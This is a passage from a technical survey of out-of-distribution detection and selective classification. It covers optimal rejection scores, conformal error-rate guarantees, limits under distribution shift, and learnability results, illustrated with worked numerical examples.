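In that example, with φ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the weight on g is 0.9 and the scores are 0.13 for A, 1.0 for B and 14.5 for C. The score gives the same order as r only if α is below about 0.025, where selective risk has about 40 times the weight of accepted OOD inputs. One reason is that r cannot exceed 1, while g has no upper limit. Unless α is very small, g determines the outcome where OOD inputs are concentrated, and r matters mainly among inputs with a low g.

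The score does not contain p, because the objective treats the ID and OOD populations separately. The threshold only has to produce the required coverage φ, so held-out ID data is enough to set it, but computing the score still requires g.

The weighted sum does not depend on this objective. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a weighted sum of r and g for three formulations: one with a penalty for each kind of error, one with limits on the shares of ID and OOD inputs accepted, and one with limits on precision and recall.

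An earlier method, SIRC, which Guoxuan Xia and Christos-Savvas Bouganis proposed in 2022, instead multiplies 1 − max p_k by a factor that grows as a second score indicates more strongly that the input is OOD. If the maximum softmax probability is 0.999, the product stays small unless the factor is in the hundreds, whereas a sum can reject the input because of g alone. Franc and colleagues conclude that SIRC is not optimal when its two scores are the true r and g. With g learned from real OOD images, their sum did better than r or g alone on all five OOD sets they paired with ImageNet.

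### A price for each kind of error

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, start from costs. Rejecting an ID input costs c_in, accepting an OOD input costs c_out, and accepting an ID mistake costs 1 − c_in − c_out. At x, rejection has an expected cost of c_in·p_I(x), and acceptance has an expected cost of

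(1 − c_in − c_out)·r(x)·p_I(x) + c_out·p_O(x).

Dividing both by p_I(x) shows that the detector should reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out)·r(x) + c_out·g(x) > c_in.

The rule should also reject any input with an ID density of zero. If c_out = 0, it thresholds only r, which is Chow's rule. If c_in + c_out = 1, misclassifying ID inputs carries no penalty and the rule thresholds only g. Because c_in and c_out determine both the weights and the threshold, neither needs to be tuned on held-out data. The values of c_in and c_out must also reflect how common OOD inputs are.

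For the three regions, suppose the penalty is 0.8 for an accepted mistake and 0.1 for each of the other two errors. The full rule rejects B and C. A rule that ignores OOD inputs rejects only B, where r exceeds 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and a rule that ignores ID mistakes rejects only C, where g exceeds 1. If the ID and OOD populations count equally, the total penalty is 0.043 for the full rule, 0.120 for r alone and 0.086 for g alone.

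Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the full rule is Chow's rule with a threshold that varies from input to input. The detector accepts x if

r(x) ≤ (c_in − c_out·g(x)) / (1 − c_in − c_out).

The detector should tolerate less risk at x when OOD inputs are more common there relative to ID inputs, but a fixed threshold on r sets the same limit at every x.

### How Chow's rule fails

One of Narasimhan and colleagues' examples has two classes on a line, each with a Gaussian distribution. Put the centres at −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 and equal numbers of inputs in each class. The conditional risk is then

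r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(2|x|)),

which is highest, at 0.5, halfway between the classes. An input at x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer centre, so it is almost certainly not ID. Its conditional risk is about two in a billion. Chow's rule would accept it and reject inputs near 0, which are ambiguous but perfectly ordinary.

The rule can also fail when OOD inputs come from a single new class. Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier learned nine. Let u(x) be the probability that x belongs to the tenth. The classifier's probabilities for the other nine must add up to one, so each is the true probability divided by 1 − u(x), and u(x) can't be recovered from them. For example, if the nine known classes are equally likely at x, the classifier gives each of them 1/9, whether u(x) is 0.01 or 0.99. An ideal detector would accept the input in the first case and reject it in the second,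 but any rule based on the classifier's probabilities makes the same decision in both.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for every fixed threshold on maximum softmax probability, there is a distribution for which the threshold gives a different decision from the optimal one on every input. The printed proof swaps "accept" and "reject", but the result holds once this is corrected. The proof uses extreme distributions, where the classifier can only guess among the known classes at every input, so it rules out a general guarantee but does not show that large failures are typical. They also plot a less artificial example with four Gaussian classes, in which the classifier is more confident on the class left out of training than on the three it was trained on. The maximum logit also fails in this example.

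They also describe the best rule for a new class as rejecting inputs with a *high* maximum softmax probability, the reverse of usual practice. But the threshold in that rule changes with x and depends on u(x). If we write out the terms, the softmax probabilities cancel and the rule rejects inputs with a high u(x). Reversing the usual score would not produce this rule.

A better OOD detector can likewise do worse on the joint task. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, a detector that used only its estimate of the density ratio had an AUROC of 0.905 on LSUN scene photographs, against 0.896 for one of Narasimhan and colleagues' weighted sums. But its combined error, averaged over all coverages, was higher, at 0.246 against 0.226. The comparison is rough because the two measures come from runs with different training mixtures, and the methods also train their classifiers differently.

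### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no score computed only from a classifier trained on ID classes will close the gap. Training doesn't require such a classifier to learn what separates all of its classes from everything else, so its outputs and features may contain little information about g.

In their experiments on outputs, they looked for inputs where the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and human annotators had recorded which ones. Five networks gave these images much higher uncertainty than other ID images. Scores based on the logits could barely distinguish them from real OOD images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. These photographs resemble region B of the example because the classifier's prediction often differs from the single official label, but the images are ordinary ID inputs.

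In the opposite case, such as region C, the classifier is confident on an OOD input. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 cars and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks. For networks trained on ImageNet, the logit-based scores did no better than chance on photographs of striped textures. When the threshold on maximum softmax probability was set to accept 95% of ID images, it also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 such networks and three OOD sets.

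They found similar figures for a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. At the same threshold, the scores accepted about 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, a question-answering dataset. The SNLI result is weak evidence for their argument. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well classify its pairs correctly, and many users would want it to accept them.

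Li and colleagues tested features by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and measuring how well it separated new examples. This "oracle" has information that no real detector would have. Even with the largest network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on the ImageNet-OOD images was more than 5 points below perfect. This shortfall is a limit only for linear classifiers, although Li and colleagues call it irreducible for any feature-based method. A non-linear classifier might separate the features better.

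Useful features are also hard to pick out. Li and colleagues reduced the features to a few principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and kept the number that worked best for each OOD set. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. The likelihood ratio also changes with the OOD distribution, so a direction that matters for one OOD set may be irrelevant for another.

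A model of the ID density does not solve this problem, because g also depends on the OOD density. In one of their examples, ID and OOD inputs have Gaussian distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. The likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x. An input at −3 is rare among ID inputs but even rarer among OOD inputs, so it should get a very low score. Ranking inputs by low ID density gives it a high score and has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for g. A badly wrong density model with a mean far below zero would give larger values of x higher scores and so reach 0.92, which shows that a more accurate model of the ID data can be a worse detector.

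Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by measuring only epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that this uncertainty vanishes as ID data accumulates, even though OOD inputs can still occur. They illustrated this with a Bayesian model of a network's last layer, which became worse at OOD detection as its training set grew. The argument is most convincing for models like this one, where enough data determines the parameters. Large networks can make the same predictions on all ID inputs and still differ on other inputs, so disagreement within an ensemble may remain useful for OOD detection, though this is not guaranteed.

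Adding an OOD class during training helps only if its examples resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD class. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD but had trouble recognizing hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models should represent uncertainty, supports the general criticism by arguing that predictive uncertainty does not distinguish ambiguity within the domain from doubt about whether an input belongs to it.

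### When r and g rank inputs alike

These arguments show that r and g can disagree, but not how often it matters. If g rises whenever r does, every optimal score described above ranks inputs in the same order, and a classifier's uncertainty ranks them correctly for out-of-distribution detection even though it measures something else.

This happens, for example, if OOD inputs have the same distribution as the classifier's mistakes. The OOD density is then r(x)p_I(x)/e, so g(x) = r(x)/e. Ranking by r is therefore optimal for both tasks.

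It can also happen with a new class, depending on where the class lies. In the example with two Gaussian classes centred at −1 and 1, the OOD inputs could come from a third Gaussian class with the same spread. If its centre is at 0, both r and g are highest at 0 and fall with distance from it. Ranking by r then gives an OOD AUROC of 0.64, the highest any score can achieve. If the centre is at 3 instead, most OOD inputs lie far from the boundary between the known classes, so the classifier is very confident about them. The OOD AUROC is then 0.08 for r and 0.96 for g. In both cases, r has an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out mistakes.

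Both kinds of OOD input occur in practice. An animal that looks like a cross between two known species may confuse a classifier, as the class at 0 does. Li and colleagues also found OOD classes that, like the class at 3, lie far from an ImageNet network's decision boundaries and receive high confidence.

Some results are more favourable to uncertainty scores. Among 54 networks tested on ImageNet, those with higher ID accuracy generally had a higher OOD AUROC with maximum softmax probability as the score. The relation was close to linear for the less accurate networks but much looser above about 75% accuracy, where the pre-training data mattered more. Some of the best networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which is the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, so those images were not really new to these networks.

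*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, and found that accuracy did not reliably indicate how well they detected OOD inputs. Part of the trend across the 54 networks may therefore reflect differences in architecture and pre-training. A trend across networks also does not show that r and g agree within any one of them, since a better network may have features that are more useful for both tasks.

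Uncertainty scores may also work better than the theory of r suggests because a network's confidence is only an estimate of 1 − r(x). Training does little to constrain that estimate where ID inputs are rare, and the resulting errors can improve OOD detection. Suppose the network in the three-region example had a confidence of only 0.5 in region C, where it is right 95% of the time. Its uncertainty would then rank C above B, as g does. This error would lower its AUROC on held-out mistakes from 0.84 to 0.81 but raise its OOD AUROC from 0.79 to 0.91. A developer who used held-out data to correct the confidence in C would undo that gain.

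## Error-rate guarantees from held-out data and where they stop

A developer can measure a detector's error rates even if its score is far from optimal. Held-out ID data is enough to control false alarms, whatever OOD inputs arrive. It is enough to control the error rate among accepted inputs only if OOD inputs are rare, and it cannot guarantee that the detector catches any minimum share of OOD inputs.

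### False alarms

Suppose a developer has 999 held-out inputs and wants a false-alarm rate of 5%. The developer flags any new input that scores above the 950th smallest held-out score. If the new input is ID, its score and the 999 others are exchangeable, so every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags it only if it is among the 50 highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

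This is the basic step of conformal prediction, a family of methods that give any score a known error rate. It works even for a useless score, since a threshold on random numbers would also flag 5% of ID inputs. The argument uses only ID inputs, so the guarantee holds regardless of what the OOD inputs look like or how many there are.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value. For n held-out inputs,

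p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least u(x)) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags x if p(x) is at most 0.05.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out samples a developer might have drawn. For one particular sample, the rate is the share of the ID distribution that scores above the chosen threshold. If we replace each score with the share of ID inputs that score below it, the 999 held-out values become uniform between 0 and 1. The 950th smallest then has a Beta(950, 50) distribution, so the share above it has a Beta(50, 950) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. This means 95% of developers who followed this procedure would get a rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% can use the 961st smallest score as the threshold instead, which lowers the average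 rate to 3.9%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested whether false-alarm rates follow the predicted Beta distribution, using about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate on each of 53 separate samples of 10,000 images, then measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates followed the predicted distribution closely.

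Bates and colleagues also give a correction that holds at all thresholds simultaneously, at a confidence level the user chooses. With 1,000 held-out inputs and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Novello and colleagues use such corrections to compute a cautious AUROC, replacing each measured false-alarm rate with an upper limit. At 99% confidence, this lowered most AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark by one to two points. For example, the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.7 to 89.7 on near-OOD images. The correction covers only the false-alarm rate, which is measured on ID data. The share of OOD images caught is still measured on the benchmark's own OOD sets and may be quite different on others.

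### What exchangeability requires

The held-out inputs must not have been used to build the score. The Mahalanobis threshold of Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, which gave too many false alarms, probably broke this condition.

Calibrating the threshold on training data also raises the false-alarm rate above its target. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) did this in 96 settings with a target of 10%, and the false-alarm rate averaged 19.4%. Thresholds set on held-out test inputs gave 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between training and test data. But CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same distribution, so for networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more likely cause is that the networks were fitted to the training images.

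Inputs under covariate shift are not exchangeable with the held-out data either. If a developer counts blurred photographs as ID but has only sharp ones to calibrate on, the detector may flag far more than 5% of the blurred ones.

Even without any shift, the 5% target applies to ID inputs as a whole. If one class makes up 5% of ID inputs, a detector could flag every member of that class, accept everything else and still meet the target. A separate threshold for each predicted class would limit false alarms among inputs assigned to that class. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026), a study of models that predict plasma stability in fusion devices, calibrates its error bars similarly, with a separate limit for each range of predicted values.

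### False alarms in a batch of test inputs

When OOD inputs are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low. Bates and colleagues show that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, can limit the expected share of wrong flags in a batch. For m test inputs and a limit of 10%, it finds the largest k for which the k smallest p-values are all at most 0.1k/m, and flags those k inputs. The guarantee holds on average over held-out samples and, like the false-alarm guarantee, needs no assumption about what the OOD inputs look like.

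The procedure can meet the limit by flagging nothing. With 999 held-out inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001, so in a batch of 1,000 the procedure must flag either no inputs or at least ten. If the batch contains only five OOD inputs, it will usually flag none, even if all five score above every held-out input. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of wrong flags simultaneously for many possible choices of which inputs to flag.

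Other ways of combining p-values can fail. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. It assumes the p-values are independent, but here they all depend on the same held-out sample. If that sample happens to have low scores, the p-values of all the test inputs tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a large batch is three times the size of the held-out sample, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly reports OOD inputs 20.5% of the time. They also derive a corrected test.

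### Errors among accepted inputs

Held-out labels make it possible to limit selective risk as well. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a fixed threshold at which the detector accepts m held-out inputs, k of them mistakes. The upper limit on selective risk is the value b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^{m−j} = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from m. If the true risk were b, a sample with k or fewer mistakes would have a probability of only δ. With 20 mistakes among 1,000 accepted inputs and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 2.9%, compared with a measured risk of 2%.

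The developer usually also wants to choose the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv do this with a binary search, which tries about log₂ n thresholds for n held-out inputs, and they divide δ by the number of tries. If the 1,000 accepted inputs come from 1,111 held-out ones, there are 11 tries and the limit rises to about 3.5%. Their proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed, although the search chooses it after seeing the mistakes at earlier thresholds. A developer can avoid this gap in the proof by listing the thresholds in advance and dividing δ by the length of the list.

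They used a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5% and set δ to 0.001. They calibrated the method on half of the standard test images and tested it on the other half.

| Target risk | Measured risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |

The network is old, but the method works for any classifier, and a more accurate one would have higher coverage at the same target.

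*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) needs only exchangeability. It uses held-out data to compute a non-negative number E for each new input. Let L be the loss if the system accepts the prediction, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. E is constructed so that the average of L·E is at most 1, and the system accepts the prediction when E is at least 1/α, where α is the chosen limit on the average loss. An accepted prediction has a loss of at most α·L·E, so the average loss from accepted predictions, counted over all inputs, is at most α. A second version limits the average loss per accepted input. Losses can take any value between 0 and 1, which suits tasks such as predicting how long a patient will stay in hospital. Both limits hold on average over held-out samples, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's is meant to hold for all but a share δ of them.

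### When OOD inputs join the accepted ones

These limits assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the held-out data. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) redefines selective risk to cover all inputs in use, including those from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong. Users face this risk, but a developer can't measure it with in-distribution data alone.

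It is still possible to work out how bad it can get. Let p be the share of inputs that are OOD, φ the share of ID inputs accepted, ρ the selective risk on ID inputs and β the share of OOD inputs accepted. If all the OOD inputs come from new classes, the error rate among accepted inputs is

[(1 − p)φρ + pβ] / [(1 − p)φ + pβ].

With φ = 0.9 and the 2.9% limit for ρ, the error rate is at most:

| OOD share of inputs | Half of OOD inputs accepted | All OOD inputs accepted |
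|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 13.6% |

The figures in the last column hold however well or badly the detector works on OOD inputs, so a developer who can limit p can still limit the selective risk. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in this example, the OOD share has to stay just under 2%.

A stricter threshold lowers the overall error rate only if the detector also rejects enough of the OOD inputs. Suppose that accepting only 50% of ID inputs lowers the selective risk on ID inputs to 0.5%. If 10% of inputs are OOD and the detector still accepts every OOD input, the error rate among accepted inputs rises from 13.6% to 18.6%, because the detector accepts fewer correct predictions but just as many OOD errors.

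### No lower limit on the detection rate

The developer needs to know something about the OOD inputs to find β. Any detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs will catch all the OOD inputs if they lie entirely in the region it rejects, and none if they are distributed like the ID inputs it accepts. The held-out data is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on it can put a lower limit above zero on the share of OOD inputs the detector catches.

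Nor is this only a theoretical worry, as the wide range of miss rates in Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's experiments showed.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same limit for a monitor that detects erratic robot behaviour. Calibration on successful ID runs bounds the monitor's false alarms on such runs. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect failures or avoid false alarms when the robot succeeds in an unfamiliar setting. Either guarantee would require failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar settings.

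Some assumptions would limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses, but they come close to assuming the answer. For example, if the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs and the likelihood ratio g(x) is at most 0.1 wherever it accepts, the detector misses at most 0.1 × 95% = 9.5% of OOD inputs. But a developer who knew this about g(x) would already know that OOD inputs rarely fall in the accepted region.

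If a detector catches all of 59 real OOD inputs, drawn at random from those it will encounter in use, the binomial formula gives 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of all such inputs. Drawing that random sample is difficult because the population may not have appeared yet. All of this concerns testing a given detector, whereas learnability theorems address whether an algorithm can find a good one.

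### Weighting the held-out data

If the developer knows how the distribution has changed, held-out data can give more. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each held-out example by the ratio of its density in use to its density in the ID data. For OOD inputs, this ratio is g(x). The method relies on the fact that, for any quantity a(x),

average of a(x) over the new inputs = average of g(x)·a(x) over ID inputs.

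Suppose the 1,000 accepted held-out inputs are 900 photographs taken by day, with 9 mistakes, and 100 taken at night, with 11 mistakes. In use, half of accepted photographs are taken at night. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night. The weighted selective risk is (0.56 × 9 + 5 × 11)/1,000, or about 6%, three times the unweighted figure.

This works under covariate shift, where the error rate for each kind of photograph stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes similar weights for label shift, in which known classes become more or less common.

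The method cannot correct the selective risk for new classes, even with the exact g. In the three-region example from the discussion of optimal scores, weighting the ID error rates by the OOD shares gives 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 8.2%. The weights adjust for where the inputs fall, but the true error rate on new classes is 100% because the classifier cannot output their labels.

The detection rate doesn't depend on labels, so weighting ID inputs by g can recover it. If the detector flags only region C, which holds 5% of ID inputs and has g = 16, it catches 0.05 × 16 = 80% of OOD inputs. A developer who knew g could therefore measure the detection rate using ID data alone, but estimating g normally requires OOD inputs.

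Weighting also fails where the ID density is zero, because there are no held-out examples to give more weight to. There, weighted conformal prediction gives an infinitely wide error bar, which *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* calls the correct answer. OOD inputs that differ plainly from the ID data, such as handwritten digits shown to an animal classifier, are likely to fall in these regions.

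Large weights cause a milder form of the same problem, since a few examples then determine the result. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. If no weight exceeds B, m held-out examples are equivalent to at least about m/B unweighted ones. In the photograph example, B is 5, so 1,000 examples would be equivalent to at least about 200.

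The loss can be smaller if only a few inputs have large weights. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the original data and 1% of the inputs in use, so its weight is about 21. If the prediction sets may miss the right label for 5% of inputs, the loss depends mainly on the average weight over the 5% of inputs in use with the largest weights. This average is only 5.2, so the held-out sample is worth about four times its worst-case value.

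These calculations assume the weights are known. In practice, developers estimate them from unlabelled test inputs, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that errors in these estimates need a separate allowance.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) aim to certify that a system answers at least a given share of the shifted inputs and that its error rate on those answers is low. Without the first condition, a system could pass by answering almost nothing. They prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure, however much data it has, can reliably certify every system that meets both conditions.

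Certification becomes possible if the developer divides the inputs into a fixed list of groups beforehand and assumes that only the groups' frequencies change. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified a system in 583 when given the weights but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certifications was false. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to a question-answering system moved from Wikipedia articles to news stories, it did not certify the system.

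### A limit from unlabelled test inputs

Another way to use unlabelled test inputs is to look for a plausible set of labels that would make the classifier wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original one on ID inputs and disagree with it on the test inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

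Δ = (share of test inputs on which they disagree) − (share of ID inputs on which they disagree).

If the critic always gave the true label, each disagreement would be a mistake by the original classifier, and Δ would be exactly the rise in its error rate from ID to test inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic's Δ is at least as large as this rise. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

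test error ≤ ID error + Δ + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of ID and test inputs, and the ID error and Δ are measured on those inputs.

For example, suppose the ID error is 5% and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of ID inputs and 25% of test inputs. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points, so the test error is at most 5 + 22 + 4.8 = 31.8%.

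The assumption is plausible if the true labels follow a fairly simple rule, because the critic is chosen to disagree with the classifier and the true labels are not. In tests on 11 image datasets, a critic that used the classifier's logits gave a valid upper limit on the error rate for 98.9% of shifts. A critic that used all of the classifier's features gave a valid limit for every shift, but its limits were on average 28 percentage points from the true error, compared with 15 for the critic that used logits. Estimates from four earlier methods were off by only 7 to 11 points, but they were too low in at least 70% of cases.

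The limit was less reliable for networks trained to make ID and test inputs look alike. For these networks, the share of valid limits from logits fell to 75%. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such training also makes it harder for a critic to treat the two groups differently.

The same reasoning shows why new classes are difficult. If every test input comes from a new class, the classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 100%, so the assumption requires a Δ of at least 0.95. Rosenfeld and Garg note that a critic with discrepancy Δ can tell ID from test inputs with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2, by checking whether it agrees with the classifier. Ignoring the allowance for sampling error, the limit therefore holds here only if the critic can separate the two groups with at least 97.5% accuracy. It may reach that accuracy for OOD inputs that are easy to recognise, but not for dogs that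 the network represents much like trucks. Unlabelled inputs can't show whether the assumption holds, because the assumption is equivalent to the limit, apart from sampling error.

### Detectors that learn from the inputs they receive

Some detectors try to make up for missing OOD data by updating during use. One design stores the test inputs that looked most suspicious and gives new inputs a higher score if they resemble the stored ones. Balachandran found that these updates can make such detectors worse.

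The method adds a fixed fraction of every batch to the store. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, the additions are unusual ID inputs. Similar ID inputs then look more suspicious, so the detector adds more of them. Let ρ now stand for the share of the store that is really ID. In the experiments, the share of ID inputs among new additions was close to a + bρ, with a about 0.05 and b about 0.947. The store stops changing on average when ρ = a + bρ, which gives

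ρ = a/(1 − b) ≈ 0.94.

Nearly everything in the store of "OOD" examples is then ID.

This happened most readily when OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, because most batches then contained none. In these streams, where at most 10% of inputs were OOD, more than 90% of the store was ID. The detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower with updates than without, and 0.114 lower when the whole experiment was repeated with new random seeds. Detectors that instead stored the inputs that looked most ID lost only about 0.03.

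The remedy is to compare each candidate only with a fixed set of held-out ID inputs, never with the store, so that mistakes already in the store can't lead to more. In 4,800 runs, the share of ID inputs in the store never rose above 11.1%, and false alarms averaged 5.6% against a target of 10%. On this evidence, though, a detector that is never updated would do just as well. The repaired detector still ranks inputs by its original score, and using the store to flag additional inputs did not improve detection at the same false-alarm rate.

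A fixed threshold can still become outdated if ID inputs change. Balachandran's second method resets the threshold using unlabelled test inputs and needs an upper limit on the OOD share. Suppose the limit is 10% and the target false-alarm rate is 5%. Ignoring the margin for sampling error, the detector flags the top 4.5% of all inputs. Since at least 90% of inputs are ID, the false-alarm rate is at most 4.5/90, or 5%, even if every flagged input is ID. But if 10% of inputs really are OOD, a detector that flags only 4.5% of inputs can catch at most 45% of the OOD ones.

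The method can also estimate the upper limit from the test inputs, though this requires an extra assumption about how OOD inputs score. With a 10% target, this version's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% in the 1,695 runs where the old threshold had given clearly too many false alarms. The median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labelled ID inputs would have achieved.

Balachandran proves that some loss is unavoidable by comparing two situations in which the unlabelled scores have the same distribution. In the first, the ID inputs have changed and more of them have high scores. In the second, the ID inputs are unchanged, but OOD inputs have arrived whose scores are distributed like the top 10% of ID scores. If 5% of inputs are OOD in the second situation, the high-scoring group makes up 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5% of all inputs in both situations.

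To keep false alarms to 10% in the first situation, the detector can flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the high-scoring group. In the second situation, it can't distinguish the OOD members of that group from the rest, so it catches at most 69% of the OOD inputs. A developer with labels could tell the two situations apart and, in the second, set a threshold that catches all the OOD inputs.

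## What can be learned without out-of-distribution examples

Some results in learning theory guarantee that an algorithm, given enough data, will find a detector nearly as good as the best available one. ID data is enough for such a guarantee in misclassification detection, but for OOD detection the developer must also make assumptions about where OOD inputs lie or have additional data that includes some.

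### What a learning guarantee promises

The usual guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An algorithm PAC-learns a task if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some sample size N(ε, δ) is enough for it to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose expected loss is within ε of the best rule in a given class. The same N must work for every distribution the data might come from.

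This is easy to achieve for a short list of rules. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the loss on each input lies between 0 and 1. With n independent examples, the measured loss of every candidate is within ε/2 of its true loss with probability at least

1 − 2·1,000·exp(−nε²/2).

When that happens, the candidate with the lowest measured loss is within ε of the best one. For ε = δ = 0.05, about 8,500 examples are enough for any distribution.

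For infinite classes, the relevant measure of size is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in the class can assign every possible pattern of two labels. Two-class learning is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

Misclassification detection fits this framework. Once the classifier is fixed, each held-out input can be labelled "right" or "wrong" according to whether the classifier gets it right, and a detector is a rule for predicting that label. The loss could be 1 for accepting a mistake, 0.1 for rejecting any input and 0 otherwise. A developer can measure this loss on held-out data, so the calculation for 1,000 candidates applies unchanged. It guarantees that the chosen detector performs nearly as well as the best candidate, though all the candidates may be poor.

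In OOD detection, the loss also depends on how many OOD inputs the detector accepts, and ID data contains no information about that.

### Two domains with the same ID data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the PAC definition to this case. They call a combination of an ID and an OOD distribution a domain. The algorithm gets only ID examples and must perform nearly as well as the best detector in its class on every domain in a given collection.

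Learning to detect OOD inputs without OOD examples can be impossible. For example, suppose ID inputs take only two values, a and b, equally often. In one domain every OOD input is a, and in another every OOD input is b.

| Score | AUROC if OOD inputs are a | AUROC if OOD inputs are b |
|---|---|---|
| a above b | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| b above a | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| a and b tied | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best possible AUROC is 0.75 in both domains, but any one score's two AUROCs add up to 1. Every score therefore averages 0.5 over the two domains, which is 0.25 below the best. The ID examples have the same distribution in both domains, so an algorithm can't use them to adapt its choice of score to the domain, however many it has. Choosing a score at random doesn't improve the average either.

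Fang and colleagues prove a general version. If the collection includes every domain, no algorithm can learn OOD detection when performance is measured by AUROC and its class contains two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. The same is true for error rate if the class contains two detectors that flag different inputs.

For error rates, there is a second obstacle, which is that the share p of inputs that are OOD is unknown. Let R_in be a detector's error rate on ID inputs and R_out its error rate on OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires

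min [(1 − p)R_in + pR_out] = (1 − p)·min R_in + p·min R_out

for every p below 1, where each minimum is over all detectors in the class (strictly, an infimum). In other words, the class must contain detectors that come arbitrarily close to the best error rate on ID inputs and on OOD inputs at the same time. The reason is that the algorithm's output can't depend on p. It must be nearly optimal when p is 0, where only ID errors count, and also when p is close to 1, where almost only OOD errors count.

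The three-region example from the discussion of optimal scores violates this condition. If we ignore wrong class labels, accepting everything makes no errors on ID inputs and flagging everything makes none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But at p = 0.5 the best detector flags only region C and has an error rate of 12.5%. At p = 0.01 accepting everything is better, with an error rate of 1% compared with 5.2% for flagging only region C. Even given both distributions exactly, an algorithm could not determine which of these detectors to return without also being given p.

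Both examples rely on ID and OOD inputs overlapping. Fang and colleagues show that learning can fail even without overlap. When success is measured by error rate, learning fails if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input as OOD, and has no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary learning possible, but it contributes to this failure because such a class can't fit every possible arrangement of ID inputs.

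### Cases where learning is possible

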